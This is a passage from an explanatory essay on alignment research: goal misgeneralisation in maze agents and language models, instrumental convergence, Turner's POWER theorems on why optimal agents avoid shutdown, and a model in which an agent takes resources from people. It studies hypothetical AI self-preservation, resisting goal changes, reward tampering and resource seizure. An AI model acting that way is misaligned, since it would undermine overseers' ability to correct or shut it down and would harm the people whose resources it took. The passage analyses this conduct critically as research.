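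Another experiment trained ten people to judge by total reward and ten to judge by regret, with ten controls. Each person compared 50 pairs of clips. Both kinds of training worked, but only the regret training improved the rewards learned from people's choices. When the researchers repeated the training and then switched to an unfamiliar game, participants trained on total reward still followed it more than the controls did, but those trained on regret did not follow regret more than the controls, perhaps because learning both regret and a new game had tired them out.

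These results make it hard to name one correct model of human choice, because which model fits depends partly on what people see and how they are trained. A company could try to get its annotators to choose the way its learning method assumes, as well as adapting the method to the annotators. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave the bootstrapped return, which allows for mistaken beliefs, to future work.

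*SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between total reward and regret, in which people expect an agent to keep behaving as they have seen it behave. Someone who had seen an agent idle on a ladder would give the top rung little value, because they would no longer expect the agent to fetch the key. This would help explain why continued feedback can correct a trap, but it offers less protection at the start, before people have seen what the agent tends to do.

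### Separating goals from beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy's method learns two functions from the same choices, one for reward and one for the person's values, and trains the agent only on the reward. They prove that this reward expresses the person's goals under two assumptions. A reward function must be able to represent the person's preferences between complete futures, and the person must judge each clip by the future they imagine following it, which can be wrong.

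They tested the method on a five-by-five grid with two simulated people. Both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner, but one wrongly believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The other corners therefore seemed close to the goal, so that person gave them high values. After roughly 15,000 comparisons of clips three states long, the typical error in the learned reward was about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the program recovered the same goal from both people.

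Regret does not separate goals from beliefs in this way. If a person wrongly thinks moving left is a shortcut, a program that knows the true map and assumes the person judges by regret will conclude that something on the left is rewarding. Marklund and Van Roy's comparison of the methods assumes unlimited data and, when people judge by regret, a program that knows the true environment.

| How people choose | Program assumes total reward | Program assumes regret | Program assumes bootstrapped return |
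|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | Recovers the goal | May fail | Recovers the goal |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Recovers the goal | Recovers the goal | Recovers the goal |
| Regret, with mistaken beliefs | May fail | May fail | May fail |
| Bootstrapped return | May fail | May fail | Recovers the goal |

The bootstrapped return does at least as well as the others in every row, partly because it includes total reward as the special case in which every value is 0. But the simulated people in the grid test chose exactly as the program assumed, so the test shows that the method can work but leaves open whether it would work with real people. The method also needs more data when values are large compared with rewards. Learning slowed considerably when Marklund and Van Roy multiplied one person's values by 2, 4 and 8.

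They could speed it up again by comparing only clips that end in the same state. The value of that state then cancels, so the choice depends only on the rewards along the way. Comparing complete runs has a similar effect, because there is no later reward to anticipate. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used complete runs when they simulated human judgments for repairing faulty rewards, partly because total reward poorly predicts people's choices between short clips. But a choice between two long runs gives the program little information about which moves made one better.

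## Agents that pursue the means although the reward was correct

An agent can learn to pursue the means even when it is rewarded only for the end, because policies with different aims may do equally well in training. In a new environment, the agent may stay competent but pursue a goal it isn't rewarded for. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. An agent that just bumps into walls in an unfamiliar maze is not an example, because it has lost its competence.

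### Keys and chests

In 2019 Matthew Barnett proposed a game in which an agent might learn to pursue a means instead of the end it was rewarded for. The agent moves through a maze containing keys and chests, and picks up a key by stepping on it. Any key can open any chest, but each key and each chest can be used only once. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens and nothing for picking up keys.

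Barnett suggested training the agent in mazes with few keys and many chests, then moving it to mazes with many keys and few chests. He expected it to go on collecting keys it had no use for, much as people still crave calories that were scarce for their ancestors. To check this, he proposed comparing it with two hand-written agents, one that collects keys as efficiently as possible and one that does the same for opening chests.

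In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) adapted the game from one in Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games with computer-generated levels. They trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys had nothing to open. The spare keys stayed in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of the run trying to reach the displayed keys instead of opening the remaining chests.

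The agent earned much less reward in the test mazes than in the training mazes. This difference doesn't measure exactly how much reward the agent lost by taking detours, because the highest possible reward may also differ between the two kinds of maze. But detours always delay the agent in opening chests, which lowers its discounted return.

### Why training does not choose between the goals

Two rows of tiles show how the problem arises. In the training row, the tiles to the right of the start hold a key and two chests, repeated three times. In the test row, six keys lie to the right of the start and three chests to the left. Each chest gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9.

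One policy collects every key and then looks for chests. The other collects keys only until it has one for each unopened chest. Under either policy, the agent opens any chest it crosses while holding a key.

| Policy | Training row: moves on which chests open | Training row: discounted reward | Test row: moves on which chests open | Test row: discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect every key | 2, 5, 8 | 2.03 | 13, 14, 15 | 0.77 |
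| Collect keys as needed | 2, 5, 8 | 2.03 | 7, 8, 9 | 1.44 |

The two policies make the same moves in the training row, so training there cannot favour one over the other. In the test row, collecting every key loses almost half the reward, and would lose all of it if the run stopped after 12 moves.

When the rewards are equal, the outcome depends on which policy the learning algorithm finds more easily. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys may be easier to learn because it gives more frequent signs of progress. Each chest takes a key to open, so the agent picks up keys at least as often as it opens chests, and it must pick up a key before it can open a chest.

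A few training mazes that separate the two goals may make little difference. If 1 per cent of the training runs used the test row, an agent that collected every key would lose only about 0.3 per cent of the best possible average reward. At 10 per cent, it would lose about 3.4 per cent.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). They scale the total reward in each maze to lie between 0 and 1. If a share α of the training mazes separates the goals, a policy that pursues the wrong goal gets an average reward at most α below the best possible. Training rarely finds the best policy, so suppose it stops at any policy within ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, training could end with a policy that pursues the wrong goal, though the theorem doesn't show that it will.

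They also rebuilt the game, with 3 keys and 10 chests in the usual training mazes and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test mazes. Ordinary training produced agents that hoarded keys unless at least about 10 per cent of the training mazes had plentiful keys. The share needed varies between games. Langosco and colleagues had trained another agent on CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs to a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end in training, and when they moved it, the agent generally still ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

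Designers can also train an agent more often on mazes with high regret, where it earns much less than it could. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a second program to find such mazes for training. When this program calculated the best possible result exactly, its strongest version prevented hoarding even when only 1 in 100,000 of the original mazes had plentiful keys. When it estimated the best result from the agent's own attempts, the same version did worse than ordinary training. An agent rarely does well by chance in a maze with few chests, so the program underestimated what was possible there.

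### How to tell it from a bonus on keys

An agent can also hoard keys because the designer added a bonus for them to the reward. If each key in the test row gives a reward of 0.5, an agent that collects all six keys and then opens the chests earns 3.11. One that takes three keys, opens the chests and returns for the other keys earns 3.07. Hoarding is now the best policy, so the fault is in the reward.

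The two agents can't be told apart just by watching them in the test row, but they can be by scoring their behaviour with each agent's training reward. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent that exploits a faulty reward scores well on that reward, whereas an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly on the reward it was trained with. Here, the agent trained with the bonus earns the maximum, while the other earns 0.77 out of a possible 1.44.

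Another test is to continue training both agents in mazes with plentiful keys, without changing their rewards. The agent with the bonus has no incentive to change, but the other loses reward whenever it detours for a spare key, so it should gradually stop doing so. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' results support this prediction, although their agents trained in both kinds of maze from the start, so they had nothing to unlearn.

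Unlearning may be slower. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to reach one object, such as a red cross, and then trained them to reach another. After the second stage, the agents still preferred features of the first object. However, in the runs that showed this, the first object was absent from the second stage unless the two goals were the same, so the agents lost nothing by continuing to prefer it. Collecting a spare key does take the agent time, so training has something to correct.

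### Whether the agent wants keys

The maze agent may not want keys. *Utility ≠ Reward*, an essay based on a 2019 talk, argues that we can't infer what an agent wants from its reward. The learning algorithm uses the reward to adjust the policy between actions, but the policy does not use the reward to choose a move, so reward can shape a policy without becoming its aim. Something can also be highly optimised without having any aim, as is the case with a bottle cap.

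The essay also claims that the reward function can't be the policy's objective, because nothing can pursue what it has no direct access to. This goes too far if it means that no agent could aim at reward. People pursue fame after death, which they will never experience, because they can imagine it. An agent that understood its own training might similarly aim at reward, and the essay allows that a policy may contain an accurate representation of the reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with whatever produces its reward, as a possible form of goal misgeneralisation. So an agent trained with a correct reward for chests might aim at chests, keys, the reward itself or nothing.

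Behaviour in new environments narrows the possible explanations. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation with a test of whether a run is better explained by an agent heading for some goal or by a "device", a fixed rule that reacts to what it observes. In a gridworld, the test gave a 99.99 per cent probability that an agent had produced runs that took the shortest path to the goal's old location after the goal had moved. The probability was about 7 per cent for runs that wandered at random until they met a memorised path.

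The researchers scripted these runs, so they knew what had produced each one. But a policy that stored the correct move for every tile would take the same shortest paths and also pass the test. So the test can identify competent pursuit of a goal, but it can't show that the agent represents the goal or plans for it.

The researchers also looked inside the CoinRun agent, which has one component that chooses moves and another that estimates the value of each state. The estimates were highest beside the wall at the right-hand end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. If it had been seeking the states with the highest estimated value, it would have stopped there. Its behaviour looks more like a habit of moving right than a plan to reach a high-value state.

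The agent that tried to collect the keys in its own inventory display gives similar, though weaker, evidence. An agent that valued having keys would gain nothing by chasing keys it already had. This agent may have learned to approach anything that looks like a key.

Habits can still be predictable. Brown and Young tested 108 of their agents on 276 pairs of objects each, running 100 mazes for each pair. For every agent, they gave each object a score and used the formula from the standard model of human preferences to predict choices from those scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. The agents had never had to make these choices in training, so they had consistent preferences that nobody had specified.

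A consistent preference for keys may be all we need to predict what the key collector will do in another maze of the same kind. Whether it wants keys or approaches them out of habit would matter more if it had to do something unfamiliar to get them, such as giving up one key to reach three others. An agent that planned for keys would make the trade, and one that just approached the nearest key probably wouldn't.

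### Thorstad's objection

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that a simple agent may come to value keys for their own sake, but doubts that a modern language model would. He argues that as systems become more capable and train on a wider range of situations, they misgeneralise less often and less badly, much as people do. A language model learns from text about almost every area of human knowledge, and any current one can explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests would be a mistake. When Thorstad suggested this strategy to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which he considers far from the best model, it rejected the idea because the game rewards opened chests, not keys.

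Thorstad describes the maze agent as ignoring chests, but Langosco and colleagues reported that it opened them after wasting time on keys. Thorstad's argument doesn't depend on this detail, and the maze experiments partly support his argument, since more varied training stopped the agent from hoarding keys.

But varied training helps only if it separates the means from the end. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 different levels, and the variety didn't help because none of the levels did this. A language model's training text is far more varied, and it includes many explanations of what keys are for. It is harder to know whether the model's later training separates every means from the end it serves.

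GPT-4o also had an advantage over the maze agent, because Thorstad's question stated what the game rewarded. The maze agent had to infer this from rewards that fitted both goals equally well, and that ambiguity caused its mistake. GPT-4o's answer shows that a language model can reason correctly about a stated goal, but not that it would learn the right goal from ambiguous rewards.

Greater capability doesn't always help either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a model of how the world works and a model of what is rewarding. If the reward model is biased, improving the world model can make the agent pursue the wrong goal more effectively. For example, a better map of the maze would help a key collector find every key. This answers the part of Thorstad's argument that relies on capability, but not the part about broader training,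 which could correct the bias.

### Stating the goal and acting on it

Critics of Thorstad's argument can also reply that an agent may explain the right strategy without following it. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) calls this the knowing-doing gap. It reports a test in which Gemma2 27B, a Google language model, had to choose repeatedly between options with unknown average rewards. The model was supposed to calculate a score for each option using a standard formula, then choose the option with the highest score. Its reasoning identified the right option 89 per cent of the time, but the model did not reliably choose it.

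*PaperGuide* (2026) used a similar test with three options and two language models of about 7 billion parameters. When the models had correctly identified the best option, one chose it 42 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for random choice. Both models are small and identified the best option in fewer than one step in six, so the result is a poor guide to how a stronger model would behave. The tests show that a correct explanation is weak evidence of correct action. They do not show goal misgeneralisation, which involves competently pursuing another goal rather than failing to follow a calculation.

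Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test on a language model in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, a text map of a small grid maze with a key in it and told it to reach a goal square. The prompt explained what the key and the door were. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

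The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. Although 97 per cent of its moves were on a shortest path, three quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key. In another maze, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs, compared with at most about half if it had been indifferent between the paths.

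Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in the prompt. If so, the broad training that Thorstad relies on can also cause the problem, because a model learns what keys are for from the same text that shows players usually picking them up.

The effect was modest, however. The model ignored the useless key in 83 per cent of runs without a door, and in the maze with two paths, picking up the key required no extra moves. Arghal and colleagues also prompted an existing model instead of training one on the maze, so their experiment doesn't reproduce the mechanism that Langosco and colleagues studied. To reproduce it, researchers would have to train a language model with rewards for opening chests where keys are scarce, without telling it the rule, and then test it where keys are plentiful.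 They could also ask the model to explain its strategy and check whether the explanation matches its moves.

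## States that are useful for most goals

A key is useful only to an agent with something to unlock, so the maze agent gained nothing from its spare keys. Other means, such as staying switched on or having more energy, are useful for almost any goal. An agent may therefore seek them even if its reward is correct and its training taught it no misleading habits.

### Drives and convergent goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, resist changes to their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, and expected them to appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reduced several of them to sentences about chess. For example, if a system's goal is to play good chess, and more resources would help it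 play better, it should try to get more resources.

Such a sentence is hard to deny because it depends heavily on the condition in the middle. A program that already plays noughts and crosses perfectly can't play any better on a larger computer. Whether a drive appears therefore depends on how often extra resources or survival would help.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) turned the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. According to this thesis, some means would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

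Bostrom also gives exceptions. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain because it no longer needs to process as much information. An agent that can rely on expert advice may likewise need little knowledge of its own.

He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the agent has to resist. Many people file tax returns to avoid trouble that would get in the way of their other goals, but nobody would say they have a drive to file them.

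The instrumental convergence thesis combines a claim about which means are useful with a prediction about what agents will do. Toy models can make the claim exact, because in a small MDP we can consider every possible reward and work out the best policy for each. They determine what an agent will do only if it follows the best policy.

### A doorway between two rooms

Suppose a gridworld has two three-by-three rooms separated by a wall. A single doorway tile in the wall connects the middle rows of the two rooms. The agent starts in the top left corner of the left-hand room, and the designer puts a reward on one of the other 18 tiles.

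The agent has to enter the doorway if the reward is there or anywhere in the right-hand room, which covers ten of the 18 possible goals. It has to visit the bottom left corner only if the reward is there. Someone who didn't know where the reward was could still predict that the agent would probably enter the doorway and probably not visit that corner.

The most useful tile is the one in front of the doorway, which is slightly more useful than the doorway itself. The agent can reach the doorway only from that tile, so 11 of the 18 goals require that tile.

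The doorway's usefulness also depends on the rest of the map. If the designer cuts a second doorway in the top row, the agent can reach every tile in the right-hand room just as quickly without using the middle one. The only goal that then requires the middle doorway is reaching the doorway itself.

Researchers call such tiles bottleneck states. Some learning programs search for them, and one that Menache, Mannor and Shimkin published in 2002 uses the bottlenecks it finds as subgoals.

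### Left, right or off

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) develops a general theory of what optimal policies have in common when the reward varies in a fixed environment. It illustrates the theory with a map of eight states. From the starting state, the agent can go left, go right or enter a shutdown state that it can never leave.

Going left takes the agent through an entrance to two tiles, L1 and L2. It can stay on L1 indefinitely, but after one step on L2 it has to return to L1. Going right takes it through another entrance to R1 and R2. It can stay on either tile or move between them. The agent can't return to the start from either side.

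Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the agent maximises its average reward. The start and the two entrances don't affect this average, because the agent passes through them only once. Shutting down earns the shutdown state's reward at every step. Going right earns the higher of R1's and R2's rewards. Going left earns either L1's reward or, if L2's is higher, the average of the two.

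If the agent could also stay on L2, it would have five places to stay, each equally likely to be best. Left and right would each be best 40 per cent of the time, and shutdown 20 per cent. Since it can't stay on L2, left is best less often, and right and shutdown are best more often.

To find the exact figures, let m be the higher reward on the right. Its probability density is 2m, and the shutdown reward is below m with probability m. The best average on the left is below m with probability F(m), which equals 3m²/2 if m is at most 0.5 and 2m − (1 + m²)/2 if m is larger. The chance that right is best is therefore

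∫ 2m × m × F(m) dm from 0 to 1 = 113/240 ≈ 47.1%

The same method gives shutdown exactly half of this, 23.5 per cent, and leaves 29.4 per cent for left.

Right is the best choice more often than any other, though in slightly fewer than half of cases. Avoiding shutdown is better in 76.5 per cent of cases. But shutdown is no worse than any other single place to stay, because shutdown, R1 and R2 are each best 23.5 per cent of the time. Shutdown is best less often than the right-hand side because the right-hand side has two places to stay instead of one.

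The agent also has to look ahead for this to matter. With a discount factor of 0, only the reward on its next move counts, so it compares the shutdown state with the two entrances, and each of the three is best a third of the time.

### Measuring a state's usefulness

The percentages describe choices. To measure how useful a state is in itself, Turner and colleagues average its optimal value over many possible reward functions. They call this measure POWER. For a discount factor γ,

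POWER of a state = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (optimal value of the state − reward in the state)

The formula leaves out the reward in the agent's present state, which the agent can't control because it is already there. The fraction in front converts the remaining total into a reward per step. For example, suppose the shutdown reward is 0.8 and the discount factor is 0.9. The value of being shut down is 0.8/0.1 = 8. Subtracting the present reward leaves 7.2, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.8 again.

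The shutdown state's POWER is therefore its average reward, which is 1/2 when rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent on R1 can choose the better of two tiles. The higher of two such rewards averages 2/3, so R1 has a POWER of 2/3 at any discount factor.

L1 falls in between. If L2 has the higher reward, the agent can collect it only on every second step. L1's POWER is 0.588 at a discount factor of 0.9 and approaches 7/12, or 0.583, as the discount factor approaches 1.

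| First choice | Where the agent can spend the rest of the run | POWER there as the discount factor approaches 1 | How often the choice gives the highest average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Shutdown state only | 0.500 | 23.5% |
| Left | On L1, or alternating between L1 and L2 | 0.583 | 29.4% |
| Right | On R1 or R2 | 0.667 | 47.1% |

These figures depend on how we choose the random rewards. If we knew that only the shutdown state had a reward, that state would have the highest POWER on the map. Turner and colleagues therefore looked for a result that didn't depend on any particular set of random rewards.

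### What "most reward functions" means

Their argument moves the same rewards around the map and counts how often each choice wins. The simplest case puts a reward of 1 on one state and 0 on the other seven. There are eight ways to do this, and we can check each by hand for an agent that maximises its average reward:

- With the reward on the shutdown state, shutdown is best.
- With the reward on L1 or L2, left is best.
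- With the reward on R1 or R2, right is best.
- With the reward on the start or either entrance, every choice averages 0.

Going left and going right are each the best choice in two cases, and shutting down is best in one. The advantage of going right doesn't show yet, because the agent can collect some reward from L2 and there is nothing better elsewhere.

There are 28 ways to put a reward of 1 on two of the eight states. Right earns more than left in 11 of them, less in nine, and the same in eight. Right also earns more than shutdown in 11 cases and less in five.

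Whatever the rewards, this count is at least as high for right as for left. If left earns more in some case, we can swap the rewards on L1 and R1, on L2 and R2, and on the two entrances. The agent can then do on the right everything it could previously do on the left, for the same reward, so right earns more. Each case in which left earns more therefore has a matching case in which right does.

The reverse doesn't hold, because the agent can stay on R2 but not on L2. If L2 and R2 each have a reward of 1, going right earns an average of 1 per step and going left earns 0.5. Swapping the two sides' rewards doesn't change them, so going right still earns more, and the swap doesn't produce a matching case where going left is better.

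Turner and colleagues give "most reward functions" an exact meaning. For any reward function, they consider every way of distributing its numbers among the states. They claim that right is strictly better than left in at least as many of these cases as the reverse. They ignore ties and give every case equal weight. "Most" can therefore mean a narrow lead, such as 11 to 9, or even an equal count, as when only one state has a reward.

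The comparison between left and right holds at any discount factor because the right-hand side contains a complete copy of the left-hand side. Few real environments are so symmetrical. For agents that maximise average reward, Turner and colleagues prove a result under a weaker condition, which concerns only the long-run outcomes an agent can reach. If one choice gives access to a set of these outcomes and another gives access to a copy of that set plus some extras, at least as many goals favour the second choice as the first.

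### Pac-Man

In the video game Pac-Man, ghosts chase the player through a maze. Turner and colleagues consider a position where the player dies by going left but can survive by going another way. They keep the rules of movement but replace the game's score with arbitrary rewards.

Going left leads to a single "game over" state, which shows the final position and can't be left. Going elsewhere keeps thousands of other long-run outcomes available. Dying at once gives the highest average reward only if the reward for that final position is higher than anything the player could get by living longer. If there were 1,000 other places to stay and every state had an independent random reward, this would happen about once in 1,001 cases.

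So most reward functions favour staying alive for now, even though few of them resemble the real score. But the agent may be staying alive to reach a particular "game over" state later, since each one shows a different final position.

Turner and colleagues draw the same conclusion about shutdown in general. When a model represents shutdown as a single state that the agent can't leave, and the agent could settle in many other states, an agent that maximises average reward will usually avoid shutdown. They also apply the idea to a robot in a room with a vase. Breaking the vase rules out some possible futures for good, so most reward functions favour not breaking it immediately.

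### POWER on a grid

The two-room gridworld shows that a tile's POWER is different from the number of goals whose routes pass through it. Suppose every tile has a random reward between 0 and 1, and the agent can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring tile. As the discount factor approaches 0, only the next move matters, so a tile's POWER is the average of the highest reward within one move. If the agent can choose among n tiles, including its current one, that average is n/(n + 1).

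| Tile | Choices on the next move, including staying | POWER when only the next move matters | POWER as the discount factor approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner of a room | 3 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Ordinary tile beside a wall | 4 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Centre of a room | 5 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Tile in front of the doorway | 5 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Doorway | 3 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

For a short-sighted agent, the doorway is no better than a corner. In a maze of narrow passages, such an agent has the most POWER at junctions. Its POWER is 0.67 at a dead end, 0.75 in a passage, 0.80 at a three-way junction and 0.83 at a crossroads.

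For a very patient agent, all 19 tiles are equally good, because it can walk from any tile to the best one and stay there. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move in both directions between two neighbouring states, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 minus the discount factor. For a discount factor of 0.99, that limit is 0.01.

For a patient agent, large differences in POWER therefore come from moves it can't undo. Suppose the doorway lets the agent through from left to right but not back. The left-hand room still has a POWER of 0.95, because the agent can reach all 19 tiles from there, but the right-hand room's falls to 0.90. A patient agent in the left-hand room nevertheless gives up some POWER and goes through whenever the tile with the highest reward is the doorway or in the other room, which happens in 10 cases out of 19.

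### When seeking POWER is a detour

Turner and colleagues also give an example in which the choice that leads to more POWER is usually not the best one. An agent can go north to a state with a POWER of 3/4 or north-east to one with a POWER of 2/3, but going north is best for only a third of random reward functions.

One map with these numbers has a camp to the north and a fork to the north-east. At the camp, the agent can stay forever or walk on to the fork, where it has to choose between two end states. The agent can therefore reach three places to stay from the camp, but only two from the fork. The camp's POWER is the average of the highest of three random numbers, which is 3/4.

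But the agent should go to the camp only if it will stay there, and the camp is the best of the three places in one case out of three. In the other two, going through the camp wastes a step, so the agent goes straight to the fork and then enters an end state, where its POWER is only 1/2.

The example shows that the word "power" can mislead here, because an agent that knows its reward and its environment has no use for options it will never take. Turner and colleagues state their results about POWER separately from their results about best choices, because neither set implies the other.

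### What the count depends on

The results also depend on how we describe the environment. In the eight-state map, we can replace the single shutdown state with three that differ only in which of three lights stays on, and let the agent choose among them. With independent random rewards, shutdown is then best in 48.6 per cent of cases, right in 32.4 per cent and left in 19.0 per cent. This change makes shutdown the most common best choice instead of the least common, even though hardly any designer would care which light stays on.

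Leaving the lights out of the model may be sensible, but that is a judgment about which differences rewards are likely to depend on, and it doesn't follow from the theorem. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some ways of distributing the rewards may be more likely in practice than others, and that designers usually try to choose a good reward rather than a random one. But they argue that it may still be hard to find a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

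The theorems also assume that the agent finds the best policy. Turner and colleagues show why this matters with a choice between two states. The first leads to either of two outcomes, and half the available actions lead to each. The second leads to any of three outcomes, but two of them can each be reached by only one action out of an astronomically large number. With independent random rewards, the state with three outcomes has a POWER of 3/4, and the state with two has 2/3. But an agent that learned by trial and error would almost certainly never find the two rare actions. It would know of only one outcome from the second state, so that state would be worth only 1/2 to it.

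They therefore define a second version of POWER, based on the policies that an agent can find. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the argument about redistributing rewards to many decision-making methods that don't find the best policy. This doesn't settle whether the agents that developers train behave this way, and Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* disputes the use of instrumental convergence to argue that they will.

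The shutdown result also requires agents to optimize average reward or to discount the future very little. An agent that discounts the future heavily may accept shutdown in exchange for an immediate reward.

### Taking resources from a region

The shutdown and doorway examples involve access to places. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models resources, which an agent can collect in one place and spend in another.

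"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" models a universe divided into regions. At each step, the agent chooses an action in every region, and the available actions depend on the resources it allocates there. An action may use up resources, produce new ones or do neither. When the agent stops, it scores the final state of each region and adds up the scores. It is indifferent to a region if every possible state of that region gets the same score.

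Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that if two conditions hold, every best plan for an agent takes resources from a region, even if the agent is indifferent to what happens there. First, the agent can gain resources from the region without any lasting loss of the resources it started with, as when solar panels generate at least as much energy as it took to make them. Second, the gained resources would allow the agent to achieve a higher score elsewhere than it could without them.

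The argument also holds if the agent cares somewhat about what happens in the region. If the difference between the best and worst states of the region is worth less to the agent than the extra score it could achieve elsewhere, every best plan still takes resources from the region.

"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" illustrates this with a toy model called the Bit Universe. The universe is divided into regions, and each region is a row of positions containing 0 or 1. The agent can burn a position, which turns it permanently into X and produces one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its score is the number of 1s, and a 1 may be worth more in some regions than in others.

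Suppose people live in a region that contains 1010, and they like it that way. A second region contains 0000, and each 1 there is worth 1 point to the agent. If the agent can use only the second region, it has to burn two positions to change the other two, and scores 2. If it can use both regions, the best result depends on how much it values a 1 in the people's region.

| Points for each 1 in the people's region | People's region at the end | Second region at the end | Total score |
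|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | XXXX | 1111 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 1X1X | 111X | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1111 | 1XXX | 9 |

An agent that doesn't care about the people's region burns all of it for energy. An agent that cares a little burns the 0s and keeps the 1s, and one that cares a lot turns everything there into 1s. None of them leaves 1010 as it was. In general, an agent leaves at most one 0 in a region where it values 1s, because it could burn one of two 0s for the energy to turn the other into a 1.

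Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer critics who expect powerful agents to ignore people because there are plenty of resources elsewhere. An agent that can collect energy from the asteroid belt may also take it from Earth. A critic who claims the agent would leave Earth alone has to show that it would lose more than it gained by taking Earth's resources.

They give a similar reply to the suggestion that such agents would trade with people. Agents in the model trade only when trading gets them more than taking the resources by other means, which depends on how powerful they are compared with the people they deal with.

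Much of the result follows from the assumptions. The agent can always leave a resource unused, so having more never hurts. Nobody resists or retaliates unless the modeller builds that into a region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the theorems are not difficult and will seem trivial to readers who already accept Omohundro's argument. The agent also stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model can represent self-preservation only crudely, for example by removing the agent's useful actions if one region enters a particular state.

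The model is still useful because it gives exact conditions under which an agent takes resources. Someone who doubts the conclusion can check whether collecting resources in a particular case yields at least as much as it uses up, and whether the agent has anything better to do with them.

### Using a state without staying there

In all these examples, the agent has no reason to stay in a useful state after that state has served its purpose, as with the key in the corridor. Making the doorway useful for more goals would not change this, but giving the agent a large enough bonus each time it enters the doorway would.

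Turner and colleagues make a related point about a robot that can stand still anywhere in a room. For most reward functions, the centre of the room is not the best place to stay, but the robot may still cross it on the way to somewhere else. Passing through a state and staying in it are the same only if the agent can't leave that state, which is why their result implies that most agents avoid shutdown completely.

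The same difference appears in the Bit Universe. The agent that is indifferent to the people's region burns four positions for energy and spends all of it making 1s. Suppose the designer also gives it v points for every unit of energy left at the end. Changing a 0 to a 1 in the second region gains 1 point but uses energy worth v, while burning that 0 gains v. If v is more than 0.5, the agent burns all eight positions, makes no 1s and keeps the energy.

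As in the corridor, an agent stops using a means that no longer serves its goal. In the eight-state map, an agent whose highest reward is in the shutdown state shuts down immediately. It was never rewarded for staying on, whereas an agent rewarded for approaching shutdown stays on to collect those rewards.

However, some means remain useful for a very long time, which makes the difference harder to see. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to keep checking that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if acquiring resources has no drawback for the agent and nothing else would serve its goal better, it may go on acquiring them indefinitely.

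A small penalty would distinguish this agent from one that wants resources for their own sake, which an observer might otherwise mistake it for. Suppose the chance of a mistake starts at 1 per cent and each check halves it. If the penalty for each check is equivalent to a 0.01 percentage point drop in the chance of success, the agent stops after six checks, because the seventh would gain it less than that. An agent that received more reward for each extra resource than it lost to the penalty would keep collecting.

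## From useful states to what agents will do

The toy models show that some states are useful for many goals. Five premises connect this result to the prediction that an advanced AI system will resist shutdown or take resources from people:

- Some means, such as staying on or gaining resources, serve most goals.
- Training gives agents goals from something like that range.
- Agents plan well enough to find these means and judge them worth the cost.
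- Nothing else that the agents value holds them back.
- They pursue the means far enough to do serious harm.

The eight-state map and the Bit Universe give exact versions of the claim that some means serve most goals. Both models assume most of what is needed to get from that claim to what agents will do, because their agents plan perfectly and have only the goals we give them.

Thorstad argues that discussions of instrumental convergence often run three claims together. His own example is money.

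| Thorstad's name | Claim | With money as the means |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Realization | The means would help with a wide range of goals | Money would help most people get what they want |
| Goal Pursuit | A wide range of agents are likely to pursue the means | Most people work for pay |
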